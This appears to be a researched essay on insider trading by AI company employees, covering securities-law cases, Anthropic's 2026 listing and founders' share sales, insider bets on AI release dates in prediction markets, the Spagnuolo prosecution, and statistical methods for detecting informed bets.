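
Selling the employer's own shares is the simplest case. An Anthropic employee who sells Anthropic shares while knowing the company has secretly postponed its flagship model breaches the duty described in *Chiarella*. The SEC's awareness rule applies even if the employee had meant to sell anyway to buy a house.

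Lawyers would mostly argue about materiality. A single model matters more to Anthropic, which sells little besides models, than to Alphabet, Google's parent, which earns most of its money from advertising. Research results are harder to judge. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price in November 2026 after the company announced a solution to a famous mathematical problem, so an insider who bought on early news of the proof could easily have been losing money within days. A loss isn't a defence, but it would help the insider argue that investors didn't consider the news important.

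Most listed companies let ordinary staff trade only in windows of a few weeks after each set of quarterly results. These windows work well for information about sales and profits, which goes out of date on a fixed schedule. They work less well for information about models, because an employee can know during an open window that a release next week will surprise investors. The company's permission to trade doesn't make trading on that knowledge legal. The fraud rule also covers private shares, such as those that staff sell to investors before a listing.

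### Buying a supplier before a deal

When OpenAI and the chip maker AMD announced a large supply agreement in October 2025, AMD's shares rose by almost a quarter in a day. An OpenAI employee who had known about the negotiations and bought AMD shares would have been in nearly the same position as O'Hagan. The employee would have had no duty to AMD's shareholders, but would have owed OpenAI confidentiality and secretly used its information for personal profit.

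The fact must be material to the supplier's investors. A contract worth $10 billion could transform a small maker of networking equipment but might hardly affect Nvidia, whose investors already expect very large orders. Materiality also depends on the stage of the talks. Under *Basic*, early talks about a very large order can be material, and so can a nearly finished contract for a smaller one.

US law is stricter when the deal is a tender offer, a public bid to buy a company's shares directly from its shareholders. Once someone has taken substantial steps towards such a bid, SEC Rule 14e-3 bans trading by anyone who has material information that they know, or have reason to know, came from either side. The SEC doesn't need to show that the trader breached a duty, so US law on tender offers looks much like the European rule.

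### Shorting a company that a new model will hurt

An AI company employee may know that an unreleased model will soon do what a software company's product does, but nothing else confidential about the software company. Shadow trading is using confidential information about one company to trade the shares of another company that the information affects. The SEC has taken one such case to a jury.

Matthew Panuwat was a senior director of business development at Medivation, a medium-sized company that sold a cancer drug. On 18 August 2016, its chief executive emailed him and others that Pfizer was very interested in buying the company. Within minutes, Panuwat started buying call options on Incyte, another medium-sized cancer-drug company and one of the few left for a large drug maker to buy. (A call option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and it gains value quickly if the share price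 rises.) When Pfizer's purchase of Medivation became public four days later, Incyte's shares rose about 8 percent and Panuwat gained about $107,000. He had no confidential information from Incyte, and Incyte wasn't part of the deal.

The SEC sued Panuwat in federal court in San Francisco in 2021 under the misappropriation theory, arguing that he had deceived Medivation by secretly using its information. Medivation's trading policy strongly supported the SEC's case because it forbade staff to use confidential information to trade in the securities of other listed companies, including competitors. The judge also accepted that Panuwat's confidentiality agreement and the ordinary duties of an employee could support the claim. To show that the news mattered to Incyte's investors, the SEC cited analysts and bankers who had grouped the two companies together, and the 8 percent rise in Incyte's shares.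 Panuwat argued that he had long thought Incyte undervalued and had relied on his own research.

In April 2024 the jury found Panuwat liable. The judge later ordered him to pay about $321,000, three times his profit, but refused to ban him from serving as an officer or director of a listed company. He appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the case was still pending in 2025. That court's decision would bind trial judges in California, so it is worth checking whether it has ruled before relying on the verdict.

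Critics of the verdict say it gives employees too little warning, because news about one company affects many others to some degree and an employee can't easily tell where the ban stops. They also object that a person's liability may depend on how broadly the employer happened to word its policy. The SEC answered that the case involved nothing new, because O'Hagan had also traded in the shares of a company he didn't work for. That answer seems right about the duty but is less convincing about materiality, since Pillsbury was the target of the bid that O'Hagan knew about, while Incyte had no part in the deal at issue.

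The materiality problem could be worse for AI. Thomson Reuters' shares fell after Anthropic released workplace plug-ins, and a prosecutor would use the drop to show that the plug-ins were important to the company's investors. A defence lawyer would reply that the shares took two trading days to react, and that investors learn little about any one company from a tool that might hurt dozens. The SEC would probably have the stronger argument if an employee had seen internal plans to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, and a weaker case if the employee had shorted a broad software index. Securities law would probably have let an employee short Thomson Reuters once the public had read about the plug-ins, although an employer's policy might not have.

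*Shadow Trading* (Mehta, Reeb and Zhao, 2021) found statistical signs of more informed trading in the shares of a company's business partners and competitors before the company released important news, though its method can't identify who traded. Enforcement also depends on the SEC's priorities, and Michael and colleagues note that the current SEC may be less interested in pursuing legal theories like shadow trading.

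### Investing on a belief that progress will be fast

An engineer who expects rapid AI progress and invests savings in chip makers may be doing nothing wrong. Skill, experience and a strong opinion aren't confidential facts, and an employer has no claim on them. Investors also have some freedom to combine small pieces of information, which lawyers call the mosaic theory. As Michael and colleagues describe it, an analyst may combine public facts with nonpublic ones, as long as none of the nonpublic facts is material by itself and no restriction on their use makes the trade improper.

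But a confidential document remains confidential even if it takes skill to interpret. Chiarella needed ingenuity to identify the takeover targets, but he would probably lose today under the misappropriation theory because the documents belonged to his employer's clients. A reasonable test is whether an equally skilled person outside the company could have reached the same conclusion. An outsider can extrapolate from published test scores, but can't know that last week's checkpoint scored twice as high as the published trend would predict.

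In practice, one person may have both kinds of knowledge. Suppose an engineer has bought Nvidia shares every month for three years because she believes in AI generally, and this month she also learns that her employer is about to double its order for Nvidia's chips. If the order is large enough to matter to Nvidia's investors, this month's purchase is risky under the SEC's awareness rule, even though her reasons for buying haven't changed. In a criminal case in California, she could argue that she didn't use the information, and her record of monthly purchases would be good evidence. Buying a fund that tracks the whole market would avoid most of the problem, because few facts about one model are material to thousands of companies at once.

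Somebody who has worked with an unreleased model for six weeks may also feel more optimistic without being able to say which fact caused it. This is the hardest version to judge, because the SEC has to identify specific information that was material and nonpublic, and a general feeling doesn't qualify. The SEC would look for a document, a test score or a meeting shortly before the trade, much as the timing of an email counted against Panuwat.

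Employees who leave the company still have a duty to keep its secrets. If Shlegeris is roughly right that insiders have about 2.5 months of foresight, most of what a departing employee knows will soon be public or out of date, but a plan for a product two years away could stay material for much longer.

### Preset trading plans

Staff who hold a lot of their employer's shares nearly always know something confidential, so they need a lawful way to sell. Rule 10b5-1 lets an employee who has no material nonpublic information adopt a written plan that fixes the number of shares, prices and dates of future sales, or a formula for them. The sales then go ahead whatever the employee learns later, and the plan is a defence against a charge of insider trading.

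Early versions of these plans were easy to abuse. *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (Jagolinzer, 2009) found that executives' sales under the plans tended to come after share prices rose and before they fell, which shouldn't happen if the executives had set the dates without inside information. In a 2021 study of more than 20,000 plans, Larcker and colleagues found the most suspicious results where the first sale came soon after the plan was adopted. The SEC tightened the rule in 2023. Directors and executives must now wait at least 90 days, and in some cases up to 120, between adopting a plan and the first sale, while other employees must wait 30. Cancelling a plan after hearing good news isn't insider trading, because nobody buys or sells, but it can cast doubt on whether the employee adopted the plan in good faith and so weaken the defence for earlier sales.

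In July 2026 Mehraj reported for Reuters, citing The Information, that Anthropic was considering making such plans compulsory for all staff after it listed. This would be very unusual. 董, in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites the law firm Gibson Dunn's finding that only 13 percent of S&P 100 companies require or encourage even directors and executives to trade solely through plans. The article also says Anthropic wanted to keep sharing information freely inside the company after listing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks to staff at length twice a month on a wide range of subjects, and the more they hear, the more of them could be accused of insider trading. The plans would also spread out sales, softening their effect on the share price, but employees would lose the freedom to choose when to sell.

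The same openness weakens the proposal. An employee can adopt a plan only while knowing nothing material, and at a company where everyone hears about the next model, there may be few such moments. The 30-day wait doesn't fully solve this. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard about it, so someone who adopted a plan in the first week could have started selling before the announcement. A wait of perhaps three months for everyone would cover most of the known lead times for recent models.

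Preset plans also don't address trades in other companies' shares, the kind at issue in *Panuwat*. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* notes that they don't stop an employee from betting on a release date in a prediction market either, which falls under commodities law. A company that wants to cover such trades and bets needs a separate policy.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic set the price of its shares on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. The offering price was $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, according to Krudy's Newsweek report *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and the sale of 980 million shares raised $81 billion.

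It is unclear whether Anthropic adopted the rule on preset plans for all staff. The company did adopt a staggered lock-up, a contract that stops existing holders from selling for a time after a listing. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) took the details from the prospectus, the document that describes the company and the offering to investors. Directors and executives other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Nobody outside knows how many they sold. Another 1.7 billion shares, including some held by employees, become free to trade after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. That timing resembles an ordinary trading window. A lock-up restricts only when people can sell, so those who sell when it allows can still be charged with insider trading over what they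 knew at the time.

The founders' sales attracted the most criticism. All seven sold shares in the offering, and they had scheduled the sales in advance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had disclosed on 26 October that some existing shareholders would sell. An updated filing on 10 November listed planned sales of about 3.38 million shares per founder, roughly 1.4 percent of each founder's holding. *Anthropic七名联合创始人拟在IPO中各套现2.5亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relayed these figures from TechCrunch. The founders sold the planned number to the underwriters, the banks running the offering, at $83 a share. Each received about $280 million before fees, for a total of about $1.96 billion.

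Anthropic's founders committed to the sales before the public could trade the shares, so they were not reacting to the falling share price, although *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) presented the sales that way. The price also gives little sign that the founders profited from secret knowledge.

| Date | Price of an Anthropic share |
|---|---|
| 18 November, offering price, at which the founders sold | $83.00 |
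| 19 November, first public trade | $111.50 |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 |
| 2 December, close | $111.78 |

If each founder had been able to sell at the price of the first public trade instead, they would have received about $96 million more. By selling in the offering, each founder received less than $4 million more than they would have at the 24 November closing price.

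The founders knew more about unreleased models than the people who bought the shares. In a public offering, the law addresses this mainly by requiring disclosure. The prospectus may not misstate or leave out material facts, and buyers can sue the company if it does. For these sales, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the prospectus was complete, which can't be determined from the share price.

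Sales on the open market differ because they come with no prospectus. For *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), Novaknown checked the forms that directors and executives must file to report their trades. By 26 November, none of the eight directors and executives at Anthropic had reported a sale on the market, and one director, Chris Liddell, had bought about $5 million of shares at the offering price. Ordinary employees don't have to file these forms.

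That changed within a week. InsiderPrint's *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Insider Trading*, a page of data from the forms, lists an open-market sale of $50.8 million by Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, reported on 1 December. It is unclear whether he had scheduled it. Executives must report trades within two business days, so he probably sold in the last days of November or on 1 December. Given the 90-day wait, a preset plan could have covered the sale only if he had adopted it by about the start of September, well before the listing. That is possible, and companies often have executives set up plans before going public. Executives also commonly sell shares after a listing just to pay the tax due on them. The form has a box to tick for sales under a plan, so the original filing should show whether this was one. An unscheduled sale wouldn't be illegal unless Rao knew something material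 that the prospectus had left out or that had happened since.

### Whether insider trading does any good

The legal scholar Henry Manne argued against banning insider trading in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966), partly because insiders' trades make prices more accurate. If announcing a secret model will raise a company's share price from $100 to $120, insiders who buy early will push the price up before the announcement, and outsiders who sell in the meantime will get more than $100. Manne also thought that trading profits were a good way to pay the people who create new value inside large companies, since a salary can't easily reflect an unexpected breakthrough.

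The claim that insider trading makes share prices more accurate has decent support. In the simplest version of Kyle's model, the insider's order moves the price halfway to its true value on average. *An Empirical Analysis of Illegal Insider Trading* (Meulbroek, 1992) found that share prices moved about 3 percent on days when insiders made trades that the SEC later prosecuted. Almost half of the usual price rise before a takeover announcement came on those days. If AI company staff could trade freely, the public might well get an earlier hint of what unreleased models can do from the share prices of software companies.

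It would be a poor hint, though, because no one can tell from a falling price whether the cause is a new model, a lost customer or a bad quarter. An announcement moves the price the whole way and gives the reason. Manne's defenders can answer that companies often have good reasons to keep a model secret for a while, so the realistic alternative to insider trading is sometimes no information at all. But *Insider Trading and the Efficiency of Stock Prices* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1992) showed that prices can become less accurate overall if outside analysts stop doing research because they expect to lose to insiders.

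The fairness objection to insider trading is that the insider's profit comes from other traders, such as the noise traders in Kyle's model. Manne replied that these people would have traded anyway and may even get a better price because of the insider. That is true of some individual sellers, but market makers who expect to trade with insiders protect themselves by charging everyone more. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, compared 103 countries with stock markets and found that companies could raise money more cheaply after a country first prosecuted someone for insider trading. Passing a law without enforcing it made no measurable difference. Countries that start prosecuting may be improving their markets in other ways at the same time, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

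Manne's argument about pay is the weakest part of his case, at least for an AI company. Trading profits would go to anyone who saw the test results, whether or not they had helped to build the model. Staff could also earn as much from a failure as from a success, by shorting the shares before news of a delay. Each person would have a reason to keep discoveries from colleagues until they had finished trading, which would undermine the open exchange of information that Anthropic reportedly wanted to protect. Companies could test part of Manne's idea, because *O'Hagan* suggests that employees don't deceive their employer if it has allowed them to use its information to trade other companies' shares. If this were a cheap way to reward good researchers, some companies would presumably offer it, but Medivation's policy prohibited such trading.

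## Betting on release dates in prediction markets

An insider who knows a release date can also bet on the date itself, without working out which shares the release will move. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as OpenAI releasing a new model by the end of the month. Lawyers call these event contracts. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar products, has used the term since at least 2008, according to its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The two best-known exchanges are Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, and Polymarket, whose main platform runs on a blockchain and is closed to US traders.

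### How a release-date contract works

A typical contract has a Yes side and a No side. The winning side pays $1 and the losing side pays nothing. If Yes costs 85 cents, its buyer gains 15 cents if the release happens in time and loses 85 cents if it doesn't. Someone who puts the chance of a release at q and buys Yes at a price of p expects to make q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p, or q − p. Traders therefore buy Yes when they think the release is more likely than the price implies, and the price settles near their collective estimate of its probability. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo et al., 2025) derives the conditions under which such a price can be read as a probability. In practice, fees and the cost of tying up money can make the price differ from the probability.

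In October 2025 a new Polymarket account bet $40,000 that OpenAI would launch a web browser before the end of the month, and made $7,000, according to Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business*. Ignoring fees, the account must have bought 47,000 contracts at about 85 cents each, so other traders already thought the launch likely. If the account's owner was 98 percent sure of the date, the bet had an expected profit of about $6,000. If the launch had slipped into November, the owner would have lost all $40,000.

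Insiders can get a much better price once the public doubts that a model will be released by the deadline. Suppose outsiders know only that a company releases a model every 30 days on average, and that the chance is the same each day. The probability of a release within the next t days is then 1 − e^(−t/30). With 20 days left, a Yes share, which pays $1 if the model is released by the deadline, should cost about 49 cents. With five days left and no release, it should cost about 15 cents. An employee who knows that the launch is two days away can buy at 15 cents and collect $1.

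After the deadline or the event, somebody has to decide which side won. For some contracts, Polymarket uses an outside system in which a participant proposes the outcome and can attach evidence. For contracts on corporate announcements, it almost always decides the outcome itself, according to *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026). The wording of a contract can matter as much as the date. An insider who knew when Claude Mythos Preview would become available to selected partners could still have lost a bet on its "release" by that date if the rules required public access.

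A release date is unusually easy to trade on. Someone trading shares has to guess how investors will react, whereas a release-date contract pays out based only on whether the release happens by the date. Its holder needs no technical or financial expertise, and the people who know the date include marketing staff and anyone else preparing the launch. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that 87.5 percent of the publicly documented cases of suspected insider betting involved contracts of the form "Will this happen by that date?"

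Insiders can't bet very much, though, because someone has to take the other side of each bet. Nechepurenko counted 17,425 settled Polymarket contracts on corporate disclosures up to April 2026, and fewer than a tenth had $50,000 or more in trading. A large order in a small market also moves the price against the person placing it, as in Kyle's model.

### Suspicious bets on OpenAI's products

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over bets on prediction markets, the first confirmed case of its kind at a large technology company. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of the report. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so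 how much the employee made isn't publicly known.

Wired also published an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Anyone can inspect the trades on Polymarket's blockchain, but traders are identified only by wallet addresses, and one person can have many wallets. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on each wallet's age, trading history and bet sizes. The bets were about the release dates of Sora, GPT-5 and the browser, as well as Sam Altman's job. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, a new wallet bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never bet again.

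The most striking cluster of bets came in the last 40 hours before the browser launch, when 13 wallets with no trading history staked a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. If they paid about 85 cents a contract, as the $40,000 account did, they would have made about $54,000 between them.

The Information reported a smaller case in December 2025. Over about a week, a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000.

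None of these patterns proves that an OpenAI employee placed the bets. Unusual Whales counted suspicious trades, but it is hard to say how unusual the winning bets were without knowing how many similar bets lost. If 1,000 newcomers with no private information each made a large bet at a fair price of 85 cents, about 850 of them would win. Some of the bets also have an innocent explanation. The press was already reporting talks about bringing Altman back when the new wallet bet on his return.

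Thirteen wallets may also belong to one person, or to one insider and a dozen imitators. A monitoring tool called Insider Finder had publicly flagged the $40,000 browser bet, and anyone who saw such a post could copy the trade. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes this kind of copying in markets on military action. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain why so many new accounts bet so much just before a launch, and the dismissal shows that at least one employee used confidential information. The real number of insider trades could be lower than 77, or it could be higher, because the screen would probably miss an insider who made small bets from an old account.

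### The case over Google's search rankings

The best-documented case against an employee of a frontier developer concerns bets on search trends, not AI capabilities. On 27 May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, over bets on Year in Search, Google's annual list of top trending searches. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, Spagnuolo had access to the data through an internal tool with a banner that read "Google Confidential". He allegedly used a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon to risk $2,754,092 between 15 October and 4 December 2025, and made about $1.2 million.

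*Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley Austin, adds details from the complaints. Spagnuolo allegedly first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person of the year, then switched to the singer d4vd after Google's internal figures changed. He held about 25 contracts and was right on nearly all of them. When people online began to suspect that AlphaRaccoon worked at Google, he allegedly removed the name from the account. Google said all employees could use the tool but that betting on what it showed was a serious breach of policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket*.

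Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and with wire fraud and money laundering, which carry up to 20 years each. In a separate civil case, the CFTC (2026) is asking the court to make him give up the profits, pay penalties and stop trading in the markets the agency regulates.

On 2 September 2026 Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. They argued that the bets were ordinary gambling and so outside the Commodity Exchange Act, but they did not flatly deny that he had made money from internal information, according to the Wired report in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). If a bet on a search ranking counted as a financial instrument, they said, so would a charity raffle or a bet on a local table-tennis match. They also argued that US law doesn't apply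 to an Italian living in Zurich who used a foreign platform. Polymarket has its headquarters in New York, but a company ostensibly based in Panama runs the platform he used. Finally, they said the search data had no commercial value to Google.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. A similar dispute is under way in the case against Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army sergeant. Prosecutors charged him in April with using classified information to make about $410,000 from bets linked to the US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He has also asked for dismissal, and in August a judge allowed the CFTC to argue against it, as Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet* reports.

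### How the same law would apply to a model release

The commodities charge depends on whether the contracts are swaps, a kind of derivative the CFTC has authority over. The Commodity Exchange Act's definition of a swap includes contracts on events associated with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. Sidley thinks prosecutors may find it harder to show such a consequence for Spagnuolo's bets than for Van Dyke's, because Maduro's removal could affect world oil prices, while the search rankings mainly affected Google's own revenue. A bet on a frontier model looks more like Van Dyke's, since AI releases have moved the shares of chip makers and software companies. An OpenAI employee might therefore lose on this point even if Spagnuolo won.

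The CFTC's fraud rule, Rule 180.1, is modelled on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, and prosecutors use it against misappropriation. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) points out that Rule 180.1 is narrower than Rule 10b-5 in some respects. It may not create a general duty to disclose information before trading, and trading on lawfully obtained information is legal if there is no deception. An employee who secretly bets against company policy has probably deceived the employer. It is less clear how the rule applies to an employee who bets with the employer's permission.

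Prosecutors can charge wire fraud without a swap, but they must show a scheme to obtain money or property. In *United States v. Chastain* (2025), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a former executive of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had bought items before the company featured them on its homepage. The court held that confidential information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) notes that the complaint against Spagnuolo therefore describes at length how a coordinated release of the search results brings Google attention and advertising.

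An AI company could probably show that a launch date has commercial value, because a rival could use it to time a competing announcement. The law firm Katten lists product plans among the data that could matter to an event contract. It also thinks the Spagnuolo case may leave open whether a confidentiality policy is enough when the employer can't show that secrecy created value. An employee who bets on a minor update that the company plans to publicise very little might have a better defence than one who bets on GPT-6.

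### How researchers look for informed bets

Statistical methods can find bets that look unusually well informed, but they can't show where the information came from. Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket contracts from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet's trading in each contract on five signals: bet size compared with other people's bets, bet size compared with the wallet's usual bets, profit, how close to the event the bets were placed, and how consistently they went in one direction. They flagged 210,718 wallet-contract pairs, which won 69.9 percent of the time, far more often than chance would predict, and made about $143 million in unusual profit.

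Mitts and Ofir used profit as one of the signals for choosing trades, so some of the high win rate comes from that choice. They also acknowledge that they can't see a trader's other positions or rule out coincidence. They call $143 million almost certainly a lower bound because the screen ignored sales and positions below $500. But the flagged traders may include outsiders who were just lucky, so insiders may have made less than that.

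Roberto Gómez-Cram of London Business School and three other economists tried to separate skill from luck among Polymarket traders with a sign-randomization test. Their data covered every trade from 2023 to 2025, by 1.72 million accounts in 210,322 markets, worth $13.76 billion. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the procedure. For each account, the economists kept the event, size, price and time of every trade but randomly chose whether the account had bought or sold. They drew one random direction for all the trades on the same event, because those trades are related, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. They classed an account's owner as skilled if the account's real profit was higher than at least 95 percent of the simulated profits.

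Researchers classed about 54,000 accounts, or 3.14 percent, as skilled winners. That share alone proves little, because up to 5 percent of traders guessing at random would pass such a test. The better evidence of skill is that 44 percent of the accounts classed as skilled on one set of events were classed as skilled again on a different set, which is too many to explain by luck. The equivalent figure in studies of mutual fund managers is about 10 percent.

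The test is badly suited to finding someone who bets once on a secret launch date. If an account has bet on only one event and won, half of the simulations will match its real result, so it can never reach the top 5 percent. The economists also require at least ten events. The test also can't distinguish a basketball expert from an employee who repeatedly leaks product dates, since both could pass.

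To find one-time insiders, the economists separately looked for accounts that opened shortly before an event, bet heavily on it and then became inactive. They found 1,950, but nobody has measured how many belonged to insiders. It is encouraging that the method flagged three accounts that had bet on Venezuela, and that the profit of the largest matched the figure in the Van Dyke indictment to the dollar.

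Nechepurenko, a researcher at the Dubai company Devnull, developed a different measure, the information leakage score. It measures how much of a contract's total price change came before the news was public:

score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

If Yes opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents just before the announcement and finally pays $1, the score is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5, because half of the move came before the announcement. A score near 1 means the price had almost reached its final value before the public knew, and a score of 0 means it hadn't moved. A high score may be due to insiders, but good guesses or a press leak would produce the same score.

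Deadline contracts pose a further problem because the price of Yes normally falls as time passes without a release. In the example with a release every 30 days on average, Yes fell from 49 to 15 cents. If the company then released the model, the score would be about −0.67 even if nobody had traded on false information. Such a fall could also hide a small amount of insider buying. Nechepurenko therefore also calculates a version of the score that allows for the expected decline.

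When he applied the deadline version to 12,708 contracts on military, regulatory and corporate events, he could calculate a score for only 88. Only 12 of those scores stayed reasonably stable when he slightly changed the assumed time of the event. An AI model with web search had found the event dates, and a second check of 50 contracts agreed on the exact date only 57.8 percent of the time. Many contracts also described events in words too vague to date, such as "strike" or "custody". Of 32 contracts linked to documented suspicions of insider trading, he could score only one, on the approval of Bitcoin funds. It scored 0.012, which means almost no leakage. For now, the score is not much use for telling whether someone at an AI company placed a bet.

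### The regulator and the exchanges

The CFTC treats insider betting as fraud that it can already punish. It said so in an advisory in February 2026 and brought its cases against Van Dyke and Spagnuolo in the following months. In October it proposed rules to confirm its authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. Some states say many of these contracts are gambling, which states regulate. In June a federal judge in Michigan saw little difference between sports contracts and conventional sports betting, as Law360's *Mich. Judge Opens Door For Prediction Market Enforcement* reports. If higher courts took the same view of event contracts in general, the CFTC could lose much of its power to pursue insiders.

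The agency will soon find it easier to connect a bet with the trader's employer. A rule it adopted on 23 November 2026 requires regulated exchanges to send it daily files with each trader's name, occupation and employer, according to *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026). Exchanges have 12 months from the rule's official publication to comply. They must also report how they settled each contract and which source they relied on.

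An investigator could then list all the OpenAI employees who had bet on OpenAI's next model. The list would miss an employee who used a friend's account, and the rule won't help with wallets on Polymarket's offshore platform. But the regulated part of the market is now very large. Gayed puts US trading in October 2026 at $120.7 billion, of which Kalshi had $98.2 billion and Polymarket's US exchange $14.8 billion. The US total for that month is almost nine times the trading that Gómez-Cram and his colleagues found on Polymarket in three years, so findings from the older data may not describe today's markets well.

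The exchanges have also become stricter about insider trading. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised his market because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Polymarket and Kalshi now prohibit trading on nonpublic information, according to TradeBytes (2026). Quartz reports that Kalshi has run more than 200 insider-trading investigations and suspended two people, a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast and a candidate for governor of California. In May 2026 one leading exchange said it would require some users to verify their employer before trading in markets with a high risk of insider trading.

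Employers can act without waiting for the courts. OpenAI's policy forbids using its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets, and The Information found that more technology companies were extending their trading rules to cover these markets. A company can dismiss someone for breaking a clear policy without showing that a contract is a swap.

### Whether insider bets inform the public

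Coplan's argument resembles Henry Manne's case for insider trading in shares. Prediction markets can be informative. Gómez-Cram reports in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that the day before companies announced earnings, the markets correctly forecast 78 percent of outcomes, compared with 62 percent for analysts.

Insiders don't seem to be the main reason for this accuracy. The 1,950 suspicious accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, so their owners probably had good information. But their bets were concentrated on too few events to explain the market's overall accuracy, according to crypto.news. Prices on most subjects would probably be nearly as accurate if exchanges could keep insiders out.

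The public also gains little from learning a release date slightly early. A Yes share already cost about 85 cents when the $40,000 account bet on OpenAI's browser, so insiders could raise the estimated probability by at most 15 percentage points. Contracts on what an unreleased model can do would be more useful to lawmakers, who need months to respond. A price might show that AI was about to become much better at hacking, for example, but not how a developer knew.

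An insider's bet also takes away the employer's choice of when to disclose information. A company may have good reasons to wait before announcing a launch date. A sudden price change could alert a competitor or, in a contract about a security flaw, encourage attackers to look for the flaw before anyone has fixed it. If a company is hiding a danger that the public ought to know about, an employee who wants to expose it can explain it to a regulator or a journalist. A bet reveals much less and gives the employee a reason to stay silent until they have placed it.

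An insider's profit comes from other traders, since a prediction market creates no money. The economists classed 67 percent of accounts as unlucky or unskilled, and those accounts bore all of the losses. If insiders made $143 million in about two years, that is roughly 1 percent of the $13.76 billion traded on Polymarket in a largely overlapping period, so most losing traders probably lost mainly because of bad luck, more skilled traders and trading costs. They also chose to bet, and anyone betting on a corporate launch date should expect some employees to know it. But if outsiders come to believe that insiders usually win, they will stop betting on these contracts, and the market's prices will then give the public very little information.

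The most serious problem may be that employees can change the outcome. Suppose an engineer holds 47,000 Yes contracts that will pay $47,000 if a launch happens by 31 October, and discovers a fault on the 30th. Reporting it could delay the launch and make the contracts worthless, so the engineer has a financial incentive to keep quiet for another day. An employee with No contracts might be tempted to exaggerate a small fault. Shares can create similar conflicts, but a one-day delay usually makes little difference to a company's value, whereas it can decide the entire payoff of a contract about to expire.

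## How a hedge fund built on an insider's view of AI progress fared

Someone who has worked at a frontier developer can bet on the general direction of AI for years at a time, which takes judgement but not necessarily secrets such as release dates. The best-known attempt is Situational Awareness, a hedge fund (a private investment fund that can borrow money and sell shares short) that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner launched in 2024. Its first investors had about eleven times their original investment by the end of May 2026, but the fund lost two thirds of its value in July.

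### The essay

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. According to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, he said the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. He thought the real reason was a memo criticising OpenAI's security, but the company denied this.

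Two months later he published a 165-page essay, *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), which mainly extended trend lines. The computing power used to train the best models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding another threefold, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. He also expected large gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out long tasks. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He expected companies to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and power stations along the way, a forecast that an investor could act on directly.

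He wrote that "perhaps a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was coming. He compared them to the few people who realized early in 2020 how fast Covid would spread and shorted the stock market. On a podcast around the same time, he said that if investors priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x".

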